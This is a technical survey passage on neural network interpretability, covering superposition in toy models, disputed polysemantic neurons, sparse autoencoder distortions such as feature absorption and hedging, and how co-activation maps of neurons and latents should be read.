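Real features come in bundles. Elhage and colleagues imagine an image classifier with one bundle for animals (fur, ears, eyes) and another for buildings (corners, windows, doors). They simulated bundles as sets of features that always appear together, though at unrelated strengths, and also simulated the opposite, sets in which only one feature can appear at a time.

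When a toy model had enough dimensions, training placed correlated features at right angles so that they did not interfere with each other. When it had fewer, training placed them close together, where their overlap is positive and each feature strengthens the reading of the other. Features that never appear together tended to overlap, mostly in opposite directions.

One experiment put two bundles of three features into three dimensions. Training often ended with an octahedron, in which each feature lies opposite a feature from the other bundle. If one bundle held animal features and the other held building features, fur might lie opposite windows. Fur, ears and eyes would then be at right angles to each other, and the network could store all three at once without error. But fur and windows at equal strength would cancel, so the network would lose both when given a picture of a furry building.

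When a toy model had too few dimensions to represent every feature separately, training merged correlated features into one direction that preserved only their average. If one of two merged features appears at strength 0.9 and the other at 0.3, the model reconstructs both as 0.6. If one appears at strength 1 without its usual partner, the model reconstructs both as 0.5. A count of firings would miss the partner's unusual absence, because both features seem to be present in the reconstruction.

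In a larger toy model with two bundles, the features within each bundle were nearly at right angles, even though the model had far more features than dimensions. If the same is true of language models, features that belong to one kind of text hardly interfere with each other, and most interference occurs when kinds of text mix. The internal code may then be least reliable for unusual combinations, and the appearance of one need not mean that the network has learned anything about it.

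Elhage and colleagues also tested attacks that deliberately exploit the overlaps. They made small changes to the input, about a tenth of its average size, that caused the overlaps to add up to the largest possible error. As superposition formed, the toy models became more than three times as vulnerable to these attacks.

They caution that it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks, and suspect that some of the neat geometry is peculiar to their set-up. The toy network also only has to rebuild its input, and no combination means anything beyond its parts. In a language model, "Ireland" and "capital" together should lead to an answer that neither would alone. If a rare pair like this matters to the predictions, training favors keeping it readable. Geometry therefore makes errors on rare combinations likely but not certain.

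### The cat-and-car neuron

The toy models above have no neurons in their hidden layer, only directions. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to that layer as well, the features began to line up with individual neurons. As features became rarer, more neurons represented several features instead of one, and some models had both kinds.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had already described a neuron that fits the superposition account. The neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. On that account, cats and cars can share a neuron because they seldom appear in the same part of a picture, and other neurons indicate which of them is there. The pairing of cats with cars is then close to arbitrary.

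Cammarata now says that this was a misreading. In a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on the blog thezvi, Cammarata looks again at the familiar grid of images, thinks for a few seconds about what they might have in common, and sees a V shape. Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. Hindustan Times reports that the cat-and-car neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

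The pool tables are better evidence for the shape explanation than the dobermann. A neuron for "cats or cars" would also stay inactive for dobermanns and snails, but pool tables shouldn't activate it. V-shaped flames activate the neuron too, which again supports the shape explanation.

Cammarata has other evidence against superposition in InceptionV1 besides this neuron. *Zoom In* had shown a car feature spreading into a set of dog neurons, apparently so that later neurons could recover it, but Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination. Also, after standard architectural improvements, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the network's last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. This suggests that much of the difficulty in interpreting them came from the old design.

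Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car, and did not group unrelated things. The toy models also merged related features when they ran out of space, so the broad car neuron alone does not contradict them. But neurons did not combine unrelated features more often in the smaller versions, which is harder to reconcile with the toy models.

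Cammarata explains neurons that still seem mixed by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends from its original subject to related ones during training. One neuron first responded to "iy", then also to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses, which turned out to contain "pr" words when decoded.

Neel Nanda objects that this defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look mixed. He calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. His objection is stronger for "do it yourself" than for the V shape, because a shape can be checked against new pictures and might fail, while a long enough chain of associations can link almost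 any two subjects. An account that allows such chains needs a rule for when they stop counting as one meaning. Mowshowitz finds the work valuable but points out that the figures behind the apparent jump in interpretable neurons, from 1.7 percent in 2023 to about 90 percent now, are not directly comparable.

The argument about one neuron also can't show whether networks use superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from neurons responding to several features, and gives three ways the second can happen without the first. The simplest needs only two neurons and two features. Feature 1 raises both neurons equally, while feature 2 raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. Each neuron responds to both features, but there are no more features than dimensions, and the two features don't interfere because their directions are at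 right angles.

Even if each neuron in an MLP layer had exactly one meaning, the neurons' output vectors would have to overlap in the residual stream, because they outnumber its dimensions and only as many directions as there are dimensions can be at right angles to each other. Neurons in language models do seem closer to having a single meaning than researchers once thought. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, and Tigges and colleagues found that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely.

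The dispute matters more for explaining why two neurons fire together than for counting how often they do. If the neuron detects a V shape, its firing with a whisker neuron suggests a cat, and its firing with a wheel neuron suggests a car. If it detects cats and cars arbitrarily, the same pairs still distinguish cats from cars. The accounts differ when the neuron fires in an unfamiliar pair, such as with a flame neuron. This would be a pointed flame under the V-shape account, but could be interference under the arbitrary one.

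### A parent latent that stays silent

Counting sparse autoencoder latents instead of neurons may not avoid these problems. Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo superposition, but toy data show that they can distort co-activation even when the network has no superposition.

Suppose a toy model has four features with orthogonal directions in a 50-dimensional space. We can call feature 0 "animal" and feature 1 "dog". Animal is the parent and dog the child, because every input with the dog feature also has the animal feature, but the animal feature sometimes appears without the dog feature. Features 2 and 3 appear independently. An autoencoder with four latents should be able to give each feature its own latent.

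A standard autoencoder trained on these data recovers features 2 and 3 perfectly, but its animal latent fires only for animals that are not dogs. When a dog appears, the dog latent fires alone, and its decoder direction mixes animal and dog. Researchers call this feature absorption, because the latent for the child feature (dog) has absorbed part of the parent feature (animal).

The cause is the penalty on total activity. Suppose that every decoder direction has length 1 and that both features have strength 1. The autoencoder can rebuild a dog in two ways:

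| Way of rebuilding a dog | Animal latent | Dog latent | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Absorption | 0 | 1.414 | 1.414 |

Both ways rebuild the input exactly. The second has a lower loss because one diagonal step is shorter than two steps at right angles, so training favours it.

Absorption also needs an encoder that can turn off the animal latent when the input is a dog. If $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the animal and dog directions and the animal latent reads $f_0 - f_1$, its output is 1 for a cat and 1 − 1 = 0 for a dog. The dog latent reads only $\sqrt2 f_1$ but writes along $(f_0 + f_1)/\sqrt2$, which restores both features. This works only if each latent's reading and writing directions differ.

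A "tied" autoencoder, which must use the same direction to read and write, learns all four features correctly on these data. If its dog latent wrote a mixture of animal and dog, it would also have to read that mixture, so it would fire on cats.

Absorption can hide the co-occurrence of two features. Suppose that in a million tokens the animal feature is present on 10,000, and the dog feature on 1,000 of those. If the two were independent, the expected number of joint occurrences would be 10. They occur together on 1,000 tokens, so their lift is 100. After absorption, the animal latent fires on the other 9,000 tokens and the dog latent on the 1,000, so they never fire together and their lift is 0. A researcher would see two latents that seem mutually exclusive, even though the animal feature is present whenever the dog feature is.

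The problem can also occur without a parent and a child feature. In one case, a standard autoencoder with eight latents was trained on four independent features, each present on 20 percent of inputs. Of the four spare latents, two went unused, one duplicated another latent, and one fired whenever features 0 and 1 appeared together, while those features' own latents stayed inactive. The two features coincided on 4 percent of inputs, as expected by chance. A latent for a combination can therefore arise simply because training penalizes one active latent less than two, so its existence does not show that the network treats the combination as a concept.

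Researchers first noticed absorption in real language models, in the public Gemma Scope autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2. For example, a latent may seem to fire on every word that begins with S but not fire on "short", which has its own latent. Clarke and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a latent for a day of the week sometimes fires together with a latent for tokens that start with a space. Each then fires at roughly half the strength of the day latent when it fires alone. A threshold at 60 percent of the day latent's strength alone would drop both from the count.

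### Too few latents

Tied autoencoders solved the toy problem, but researchers who trained them on Gemma 2 still found latents that mixed features. One explanation is that an autoencoder trained on a real model probably has fewer latents than the model has features, so it has to leave some out.

The features left out don't disappear from the data. Suppose that a latent fires exactly when feature A is present, and that feature B has no latent. The autoencoder can still lower its error by adding a little of B's direction whenever A's latent fires. If a constant already accounts for B's average, the best amount is

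$$w = P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)$$

If each feature is present on 10 percent of tokens and their lift is 2, then $w$ = 0.2 − 0.089 = 0.11. If they never occur together, $w$ is −0.11, and the latent for A subtracts some of B. $w$ is zero only when the features are independent. Researchers call this mixing of B into A's latent "feature hedging".

An experiment with known features shows how hedging affects firing. It uses 20 features at right angles, ranging from rare and strong to common and weak, and a tied autoencoder with only five latents. When the features are independent, the autoencoder learns the five whose omission would add the most reconstruction error, features 4 to 8, and represents them perfectly. When feature 12 appears every time feature 5 or feature 7 does, as well as on its own, the latents for 5 and 7 each take on some of feature 12. Each also gains a negative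 component of the other's feature, probably because the two latents would otherwise add too much of feature 12 when both fire.

When feature 12 appears alone, the latents for features 5 and 7 fire weakly, so a co-activation count with a low threshold would record them as active together even though neither feature is present. A higher threshold would remove these false firings in the toy case, because weak and strong activations form separate peaks.

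Training can use the same gap by adding a penalty that pushes each latent away from inputs on which it fires only weakly. This restored the correct latents in the example above. It worked less well when feature 6, whose omission raises the loss the most, was made to occur with features 5 and 7. The latents for 5 and 7 were clean, but feature 6 had no latent. The method has not worked well in real language models so far, perhaps because the peaks overlap.

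Changing the size of the autoencoder therefore reduces one distortion but increases another. Spare latents make combination latents and absorption more likely, while too few latents make hedging more likely. In 2026 researchers were still looking for ways to avoid such blends, in *MetaSAEs* and in the work of Bhalla and colleagues.

When several latents divide up one continuous property, some overlap is unavoidable. Suppose a network arranges the days of the week evenly around a circle, 51.4 degrees apart, and an autoencoder has one latent pointing at each day. The overlap between neighbouring days is 0.62. Without a bias or a high threshold, the latents for Sunday and Tuesday both fire on every mention of Monday. They fire together because both days are next to Monday on the circle, not because the text mentions all three days.

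### A fixed number of places

Many autoencoders don't use the penalty on activity. A top-k autoencoder keeps the $k$ latents with the highest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. This directly controls how many latents fire, but it also means that whether a latent fires depends on the values of the others.

Even if the latents were interchangeable and had nothing to do with each other, the fixed total would push their lift below 1. With $K$ latents in all,

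$$\text{lift} = \frac{k-1}{k} \times \frac{K}{K-1}$$

For 16,384 latents and $k$ = 32, this gives 0.97. The 3 percent shortfall is an average, and it can be larger for latents close to the cut-off, where competition is strongest.

Suppose $k$ = 32 and 31 latents are always strong on legal text, which leaves one place. Features X and Y are each present on 10 percent of the tokens there, independently, and X's latent is always slightly stronger. X's latent then fires on 10 percent of tokens, and Y's fires on the 9 percent that have Y but not X. The two latents never fire together, so their lift is 0 even though the features are independent. With $k$ = 33, both would fit and the lift would be 1.

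Plain text can have the opposite problem. If only ten features are present on a token, the rule still fills the other 22 places with the next-highest latents, provided their values are above zero. Those 22 latents form 231 co-active pairs in which neither latent represents a feature that is present. A common variant sets the limit for a whole batch of tokens, so a token with many features can use more places than one with few. This reduces competition within each token, but tokens in the same batch now compete with each other.

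Top-k does not remove the incentive for absorption either. A dog latent that also represents "animal" uses one of the $k$ active slots instead of two, leaving a slot for another latent. One check is to train autoencoders with several values of $k$ and several sizes on the same activations, match their latents by direction, and compare the lifts. If a pair fires together more often than chance in one autoencoder and less often than chance in another, the sign of its lift depends on the autoencoder and cannot be read as a property of the network.

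## What maps of co-activation in trained networks have found

Without a list of true features to check against, researchers who map co-activation in a trained network usually compute a measure of it for every pair of units, link the highest-scoring pairs, and read examples from each linked group to work out what its members have in common. The grouping is mechanical once they have chosen a measure and a threshold, but naming the groups takes judgement.

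### Rules and neuron groups in image networks

Some of the earlier maps came from image classifiers. In *What's in the Box?*, Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021) recorded which neurons had activations above zero on each picture. They then searched for rules of the form "when these neurons are active, those neurons in the neighbouring layer usually are too". Their program, ExplaiNN, looks for the set of rules that encodes all the recorded activations in the fewest bits, so it keeps a rule only if the rule saves more bits than it takes to state. This left between a few hundred and 3,000 rules, depending on the network and the layer, whereas methods that keep every frequent pattern return millions, most of them redundant.

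One rule linked seven dog breeds, including the pug and the Shih-Tzu, to five neurons. An image generated to activate all five neurons together showed the face these breeds share, while images generated for each neuron alone showed little of it. Another group of rules linked several other breeds to neurons that seemed to respond to dogs photographed from the side. Side views are common in the training images, so Fischer and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of overfitting.

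They also tested whether the rules matter to the output. For each class, they zeroed the weights from the neurons named in its rules. Accuracy fell to zero in most cases, much further than when they removed the same number of that class's weights at random. The neurons clearly carry information about the class, but random removal is a weak baseline because it probably removes weights from many neurons that are hardly active on that class. The test also doesn't show that the neurons matter as a combination, since removing several useful neurons would lower accuracy even if each contributed separately.

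Other researchers mapped InceptionV1 by taking the 200 pictures that activated each neuron most and grouping neurons whose top pictures overlapped. This can group car neurons with road neurons, because cars and roads appear in the same photographs. To separate them, the researchers compared where in the picture each neuron was active. Similarly, neurons in a language model can fire on the same token or somewhere in the same document, and the two main maps of language models differ in which kind of co-activation they use.

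### Clusters of autoencoder latents

Clarke and colleagues counted latents that fired on the same token. They used autoencoders of seven sizes, from 768 to 49,152 latents, all for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, and the Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. In GPT-2, they counted a latent as firing only if its activation was above 1.5, which removed some noise. They linked latents by Jaccard similarity and searched for a minimum similarity that left no connected group with more than 200 members.

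Most latents had no links, and a minority formed clusters. Clarke and colleagues also compared the raw co-occurrence counts with those expected if latents activated independently. The observed counts were more spread out, with many latents co-occurring much less than expected and some co-occurring more. Both clusters and higher-than-expected co-occurrence became less common as the autoencoders grew.

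Clarke and colleagues describe most latents as independent, which is a stronger claim than the graph supports. Two independent latents that each fire on one token in a thousand have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.0005, and two that never fire together have a similarity of 0. Neither pair would get a link, so an isolated latent may still fire with some other latents far less often than chance would predict. The graph can also miss latents that fire together more often than chance. The animal and dog features in the earlier toy example have a lift of 100, but their Jaccard similarity is only 0.1 because one is ten times as common as the other. Clarke and colleagues chose the measure partly to discount such cases, where one latent fires whenever another does.

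The trend with size also needs some care, because the limit of 200 is about a quarter of the latents in the smallest autoencoder but only 0.4 percent of those in the largest. The comparison with expected counts avoids this problem, but it has too little data for large autoencoders. In the larger GPT-2 autoencoders, about 30 latents fire on each token, making 435 co-active pairs, while the largest autoencoder has about 1.2 billion possible pairs. In a sample of 2,048,000 tokens, the size that Clarke and colleagues used to count active latents, the average pair would fire together about 0.7 times. With 768 latents, the average could be as high as 3,000. Some of the apparent independence in large autoencoders may therefore only reflect too small a sample.

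The clusters can also lack members that clearly belong. One cluster in Gemma 2 fires on the number words from "two" to "ten" but not on "one". Clarke and colleagues trained a classifier to find a general direction for number words, then looked for latents pointing in a similar direction. The closest match fires most strongly on "one", but it rarely fired with the latents in the cluster. They suspect absorption as the cause. A cluster of months in GPT-2 similarly lacks May, although the autoencoder has a latent for it.

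### Composition or ambiguity

Clarke and colleagues found that many clusters fit one of two descriptions. In composition, each latent supplies part of the meaning and the mixture means something that neither latent means alone. Their best example is a cluster in Gemma 2 that fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. One latent, the hub, is active in every case. The others act as modifiers:

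| Active along with the hub | Typical phrase |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | "one of our most popular packages" |
| "One of n" | "one of five members" |
| "Some of" | "some of the youngsters" |
| "All of" | "all of them" |
| "One of n" and "all of" | "each of the four datasets" |
| "Some of" and "all of" | "most of the state's power grid" |

The relative strengths of the latents matter, as well as which ones are active together. When the "some of" latent is stronger, the phrase tends to describe a smaller amount, such as "many of". When the "all of" latent is stronger, the phrase tends to be "almost all of".

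Viewed alone, the hub looks like a latent for "one of", so a list of what each latent does individually would describe it poorly. The same is true of the hub in the cluster for days of the week. It marks whether there is a space before the day, but alone it looks like a second latent for Tuesday.

In cases of ambiguity, the latents represent alternative readings of one word, and several are active when the text does not settle which is meant. A cluster of five latents in GPT-2 fires on "how", with some responding to degree ("how difficult this issue is"), some to manner ("how doctors can ethically...") and some to questions about someone's state ("How are ya?"). Clear cases activate mainly the latents for one sense. In less clear cases, such as "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement, the activity is split across latents for different senses. A cluster in Gemma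 2 does the same for possessive apostrophes, with separate latents for named people, people in general ("the sellers' promise") and inanimate things ("the valve's stem"). As examples shift from a clear case of one type to a clear case of another, the first type's latent weakens roughly in proportion as the second's strengthens.

Co-activation counts can't distinguish two latents that together specify one meaning from two latents that fire together because the meaning is ambiguous. Suppose two latents each fire on 1,000 of a million tokens and fire together on 200, which is a lift of 200. Those 200 tokens could all be the "of" in "many of", where both latents are needed for one definite meaning, or they could all be uses of "how" that leave two meanings open. The two-by-two table of counts would be the same. Activation strengths don't distinguish the cases either, because one latent falls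 as the other rises in both.

Changing the context might show whether the latents active at "how" stand for competing readings of the word. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations at "how" cannot depend on the words that follow, and any uncertainty there is about what comes next. "Just how" almost always introduces a degree, which may be why the degree latent is so clear in examples like "it shows just how difficult this issue is". If the latents do stand for competing readings, adding earlier text that settles the sense of "how" should leave only one active. Adding text before "many of" should leave both of its latents active, because no earlier sentence makes "many" mean "all". Clarke and colleagues sorted their clusters by reading examples and plotting activations, so their labels are hypotheses that a test like this could overturn.

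They also doubt that composition always reflects the network. A small autoencoder may have one latent for "red" and one for "circle", while a larger one may have a single latent for "red circle". The two latents then fire together because the autoencoder is small, whatever the network does internally. Another of their clusters uses five latents to track character position in web addresses about ten characters long, and a larger autoencoder could give each position its own latent. An autoencoder for the same layer as the amounts cluster, but with about 22 active latents per token instead of 80, has a similar cluster in which the categories are more distinct and mixtures seem to play a smaller part.

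### Latents from the same documents

Li and colleagues counted co-occurrence within a much wider window, the 256-token blocks mentioned earlier. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text, through Gemma 2 2B and recorded the activations of about 16,000 latents in an autoencoder for one of the model's middle layers. They counted a latent as firing when its activation exceeded 1. They took at most four blocks from each document, for a total of up to 200,000.

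They then divided the latents into a few large groups by co-occurrence alone. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. With three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. To check these labels, they ran 10,000 documents through the model and noted which group had the largest share of its latents active in each block. The Pile records each document's source, so they could compare the result with that source. The code and mathematics group appeared with all five measures of co-occurrence they tried.

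More surprisingly, latents in the same group tend to have similar decoder directions, although the grouping did not use directions. Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict a latent's group from its direction. On latents it had not seen, it beat a classifier given random directions by 74 standard deviations. The link between direction and co-occurrence was weaker in the model's first layer than in the middle one.

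Li and colleagues do not explain why the structure forms. In the toy models, training placed correlated features close together when dimensions were scarce, and at right angles when there was room. The match could therefore come from how the language model stores features when it is short of dimensions. But the autoencoder could also produce some of it through feature hedging. If it has no latent for some common property of code, several of its code latents may each include a little of that property's direction, which would make them more similar than the features themselves. Comparing the latents with random directions cannot separate these explanations, because random directions contain neither effect. A fairer comparison would hold the document type fixed, by testing whether latents that fire together within code lie closer than other pairs of code latents.

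### Four explanations for a pair

A surplus of joint firings in a trained network has at least four possible explanations, and the maps so far do little to separate them:

| Explanation | Example | Evidence in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Shared subject | Latents for brackets and for variable names, both in code | The surplus disappears within one type of text |
| Duplicates | Two latents for the same word | Nearly identical firing records and decoder directions |
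| One continuous property | Latents for neighbouring temperatures | Each latent covers a different range of values |
| Learned relation | Latents for "Ireland" and "capital" | The output depends on the two together |

The groups that Li and colleagues found mostly reflect shared subjects, which a 256-token window is good for detecting. Many of the clusters that Clarke and colleagues found look like single properties spread over several latents, such as days of the week, position in a web address and, arguably, amounts. "Many" lies between "some" and "all" on a scale, so a mixture of the latents for "some" and "all" may simply mark a point on that scale, rather than combine two separate properties the way a red circle is both red and a circle.

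Bhalla and colleagues study such cases. They use the term "concept manifold" for the curved shape that a continuous property traces out in a network's activations. They distinguish three ways for an autoencoder to represent it. In "capture", a small fixed group of latents is active for every value, and only their strengths vary. In "shattering", each latent covers its own range of values and is inactive elsewhere. In "dilution", more latents than necessary cover overlapping ranges.

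The latents fire together under capture, fire on different inputs under shattering, and do some of both under dilution. Two latents that fire together much less often than chance predicts can therefore be closely related, because they divide one property between them. A map that links only latents that fire together more often than chance would miss these pairs.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of autoencoder on a layer of Llama 3.1 8B to see which arrangement occurs in practice. Rebuilding each property took many more latents than the property has dimensions, so they conclude that current autoencoders are in the diluted state. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders had latents that fired on years with the same last digit, and others that carried information about the decade.

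Lift can vary widely between latents for the same concept, such as years. Suppose that 1 percent of tokens are years, spread evenly over the twentieth century. One latent fires on years ending in 7, another on years ending in 8, and a third on the 1990s. Each fires on a tenth of the years, or 0.1 percent of all tokens. The latents for 7 and for the 1990s fire together only on 1997, which is 0.01 percent of tokens, so their lift is 100. The latents for 7 and 8 never fire together, so their lift is 0. Among years alone, the lift of the first pair is only 1, because the decade doesn't predict the last digit. That lift doesn't reveal that the two latents together identify 1997, which neither does alone.

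Bhalla and colleagues used couplings from a pairwise maximum-entropy model to search for such groups without labels. They first tested this on artificial data made from mixtures of 48 shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, and the couplings recovered the correct groups. In Llama, they found the groups for temperature, colour and political bias that they had already identified by other means, as well as a group they had not known about, for how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. They call this kind of recovery a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the couplings.

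The latents may also change from one autoencoder to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the random starting weights. With 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the latents appeared in both runs. Top-k autoencoders were less stable than those with a penalty on activity. Bhalla and colleagues offer a partly reassuring explanation based on the many equally good ways to divide a continuous property into ranges. Individual latents would then differ between runs while the group still covered the same property. Even so, a co-activation surplus between two particular latents is weak evidence about the network until a similar one appears in a second autoencoder.

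Neurons avoid that problem because they are part of the network. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) estimates how much each neuron contributed to the prediction for each prompt, and links neurons that repeatedly contribute to the same prompts. A standard community-detection algorithm then finds candidate groups, which the researchers test on new prompts. Counting contributions rather than activations excludes neurons that fire along with the others but contribute nothing. It does not by itself exclude links that reflect only a shared subject, because two neurons that contribute separately to predictions about code would still be linked. The groups account for a substantial share of prompts, but many remain unexplained, perhaps because the computation behind them involves too many neurons.

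### The same units on different texts

All of these maps depend on the texts that researchers run through the network. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how misleading this can be. They studied BERT, an earlier Google model that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and treated each position in the vector as a neuron. In a collection of questions from Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most were about the meaning of songs. In a collection from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events, and in novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

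In a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, two readers looked for patterns in the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 randomly chosen neurons, without knowing which sets were real and which were random. Both readers found a pattern in 80 percent of the neurons' sets. They also found one in 82 percent of the sets for random directions, which have no special role in the network, but in only 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. Across four collections of sentences, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

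Their explanation is largely geometric. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and within a region similar sentences lie close together. The sentences farthest along almost any direction will therefore resemble each other, but a new collection will have different sentences there. Some directions were more consistent. For about a quarter of the neuron-word pairs they checked, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose within a single collection. That was true in all four collections for 1.9 percent of pairs, far more than chance would give.

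In the same data, one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric, with several nested quotation marks, was among the ten most activating sentences for 56 neurons. If a neuron counts as firing only on its top ten of the 164,246 Quora sentences, two independent neurons would share 0.0006 sentences on average. Each of the 1,540 pairs among those 56 neurons shares at least this one sentence, which gives the pair a lift of at least 1,600. The most unusual 1 percent of Quora sentences took up 48 percent of the places in the top tens. Removing them did not make the illusion go away, but it would remove many of these high lifts.

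The argument returned in November 2026, after Goodfire's work on how interpretable neurons are. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents those results came from, because explanations of neurons are most useful if they predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing nonsense text, rare tokens known to cause strange behaviour, patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. It reports no experiments, so it challenges the results without giving evidence against them. The challenge is especially strong for combinations of neurons, because a neuron may fire thousands of times in ordinary web text while the pairs that matter in a strange prompt may not occur there at all. The post also proposes that an explanation should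 at least say more about the model's behaviour than the prompt itself does, a useful standard that a map linking code latents to other code latents would have difficulty meeting.

A map built with an autoencoder depends on the data used to train the autoencoder as well as the documents used for counting. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) cites earlier findings that autoencoders trained on text very different from the network's own training data often learn quirks of that text instead of patterns in the network. Two maps could therefore disagree even if co-activations are counted on the same documents, because their autoencoders were trained on different text.

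### Finding odd patterns in text

Co-activation statistics depend on the data, which is useful when a researcher wants to study the data itself. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) builds graphs that link latents occurring in the same sentence, paragraph or chapter of a textbook. The graphs show what a latent tends to appear with, which the paper calls "a corpus question". A latent present in one sentence counts as present in the whole chapter, so two latents can be linked at the chapter level without ever sharing a sentence.

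Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use unusual pairs to find correlations that nobody thought to look for. They run each document through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record whether each of about 61,500 labelled latents fires anywhere in it. They score pairs by normalised PMI,

$$\text{NPMI} = \frac{\text{PMI}}{-\log p_{AB}}$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the share of documents in which both latents fire. It is 0 for independent latents and 1 for latents that only ever occur together. High scores alone would mostly return obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", so they keep only pairs whose labels have little to do with each other.

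To test the method, they hid ten texts with planted correlations, such as Croatian full of emojis, among 990 texts from the Pile. The latent pairs revealed these correlations. A language model asked to look for correlations in the same texts found them only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts.

Latents that rarely fire can score high by chance. Two that each fire in only one document get the maximum score of 1 if it is the same document. Jiang and colleagues therefore had a language model judge separately whether each property was present in a sample of documents, and recalculated the scores from its answers. The latent pairs generally scored higher on this check than pairs suggested by a language model or a topic model.

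In 5,000 internet comments, latents for offensive language occurred with latents for race, gender and religion. In 5,000 documents from the Pile, latents for questions and answers occurred with latents for software, and latents for biography occurred with latents for lists of categories. Reading the documents explained both of the Pile pairings, since the Pile contains many pages from the programming forum Stack Exchange and from Wikipedia. Llama only has to recognise each property when it occurs, because the properties already occur together in the texts. The results therefore don't show that Llama associates religion with abuse, or biography with category lists, and another competent reader model should find much the same pairs.

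Tulu 3 is an open model made by further training Llama 3.1 8B on example prompts and responses. In 10,000 of those examples, Jiang and colleagues found that latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompt tended to occur with a latent for hope in the response. The pattern arose because the model that wrote the examples had been instructed to include the sentence "I hope it is correct".

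The latents came from the reader model, so they couldn't show whether Tulu had learned to use the sentence. To test this, Jiang and colleagues wrote new prompts that varied five properties of the original ones and collected Tulu's answers. Tulu used the sentence, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct never did. Tulu used it most when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and this pattern partly held for coding questions. Tulu had therefore learned to associate the sentence partly with the form of the problems, even though almost all the examples that contained it were about mathematics.

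## Comparisons with untrained, fine-tuned and "unlearned" networks

The finding about "I hope it is correct" depended on a second model. Tulu used the sentence and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did not, so the examples Tulu was trained on are the likely cause. Co-activation statistics need a comparison of the same kind. A statistic is evidence that a network has learned something only if it would probably come out differently in a network that had not. For a lift $L$, the strength of the evidence is the ratio

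$$\frac{P(L \mid \text{learned})}{P(L \mid \text{not learned})}$$

If a lift of 100 is just as likely in an untrained network as in a trained one, the ratio of those two probabilities is 1 and the lift is no evidence of learning, even if independent units would almost never produce it. Estimating the probability for an untrained network requires running a second, untrained network on the same text. Shuffling can't provide that estimate because it only scrambles the trained network's firing record.

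### Latents from random networks

The most drastic comparison is with a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used language models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained top-k autoencoders on the residual streams of five versions of each model. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the start of the stream:

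| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Trained |
| Step 0 | Original starting weights | Original starting vectors |
| Control | Trained | New random noise each time a token occurs |

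Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. For each latent, a language model wrote a description of what made it fire, then used that description to judge whether the latent had fired on marked tokens in a set of passages. In the largest model they tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions also tended to be closer to the trained version than to the control on measures of how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt the activations.

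The results depended on model size and on how the weights were randomized. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear gap between trained and random versions of a one-layer transformer. The re-randomized versions resembled the trained model more than the step-0 version did, perhaps because they kept the overall scale of the trained weights. A difference between the trained model and the step-0 version can therefore come partly from weight scale.

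Heap and colleagues expected random networks to yield simpler latents, so they also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. If $q_t$ is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy of this distribution is

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t$$

A latent that fires only on "Dublin" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random versions, it tended to stay low, so many latents were detecting only one token or a few. But the noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy is a sign of abstraction only when a description of the latent also predicts when it fires.

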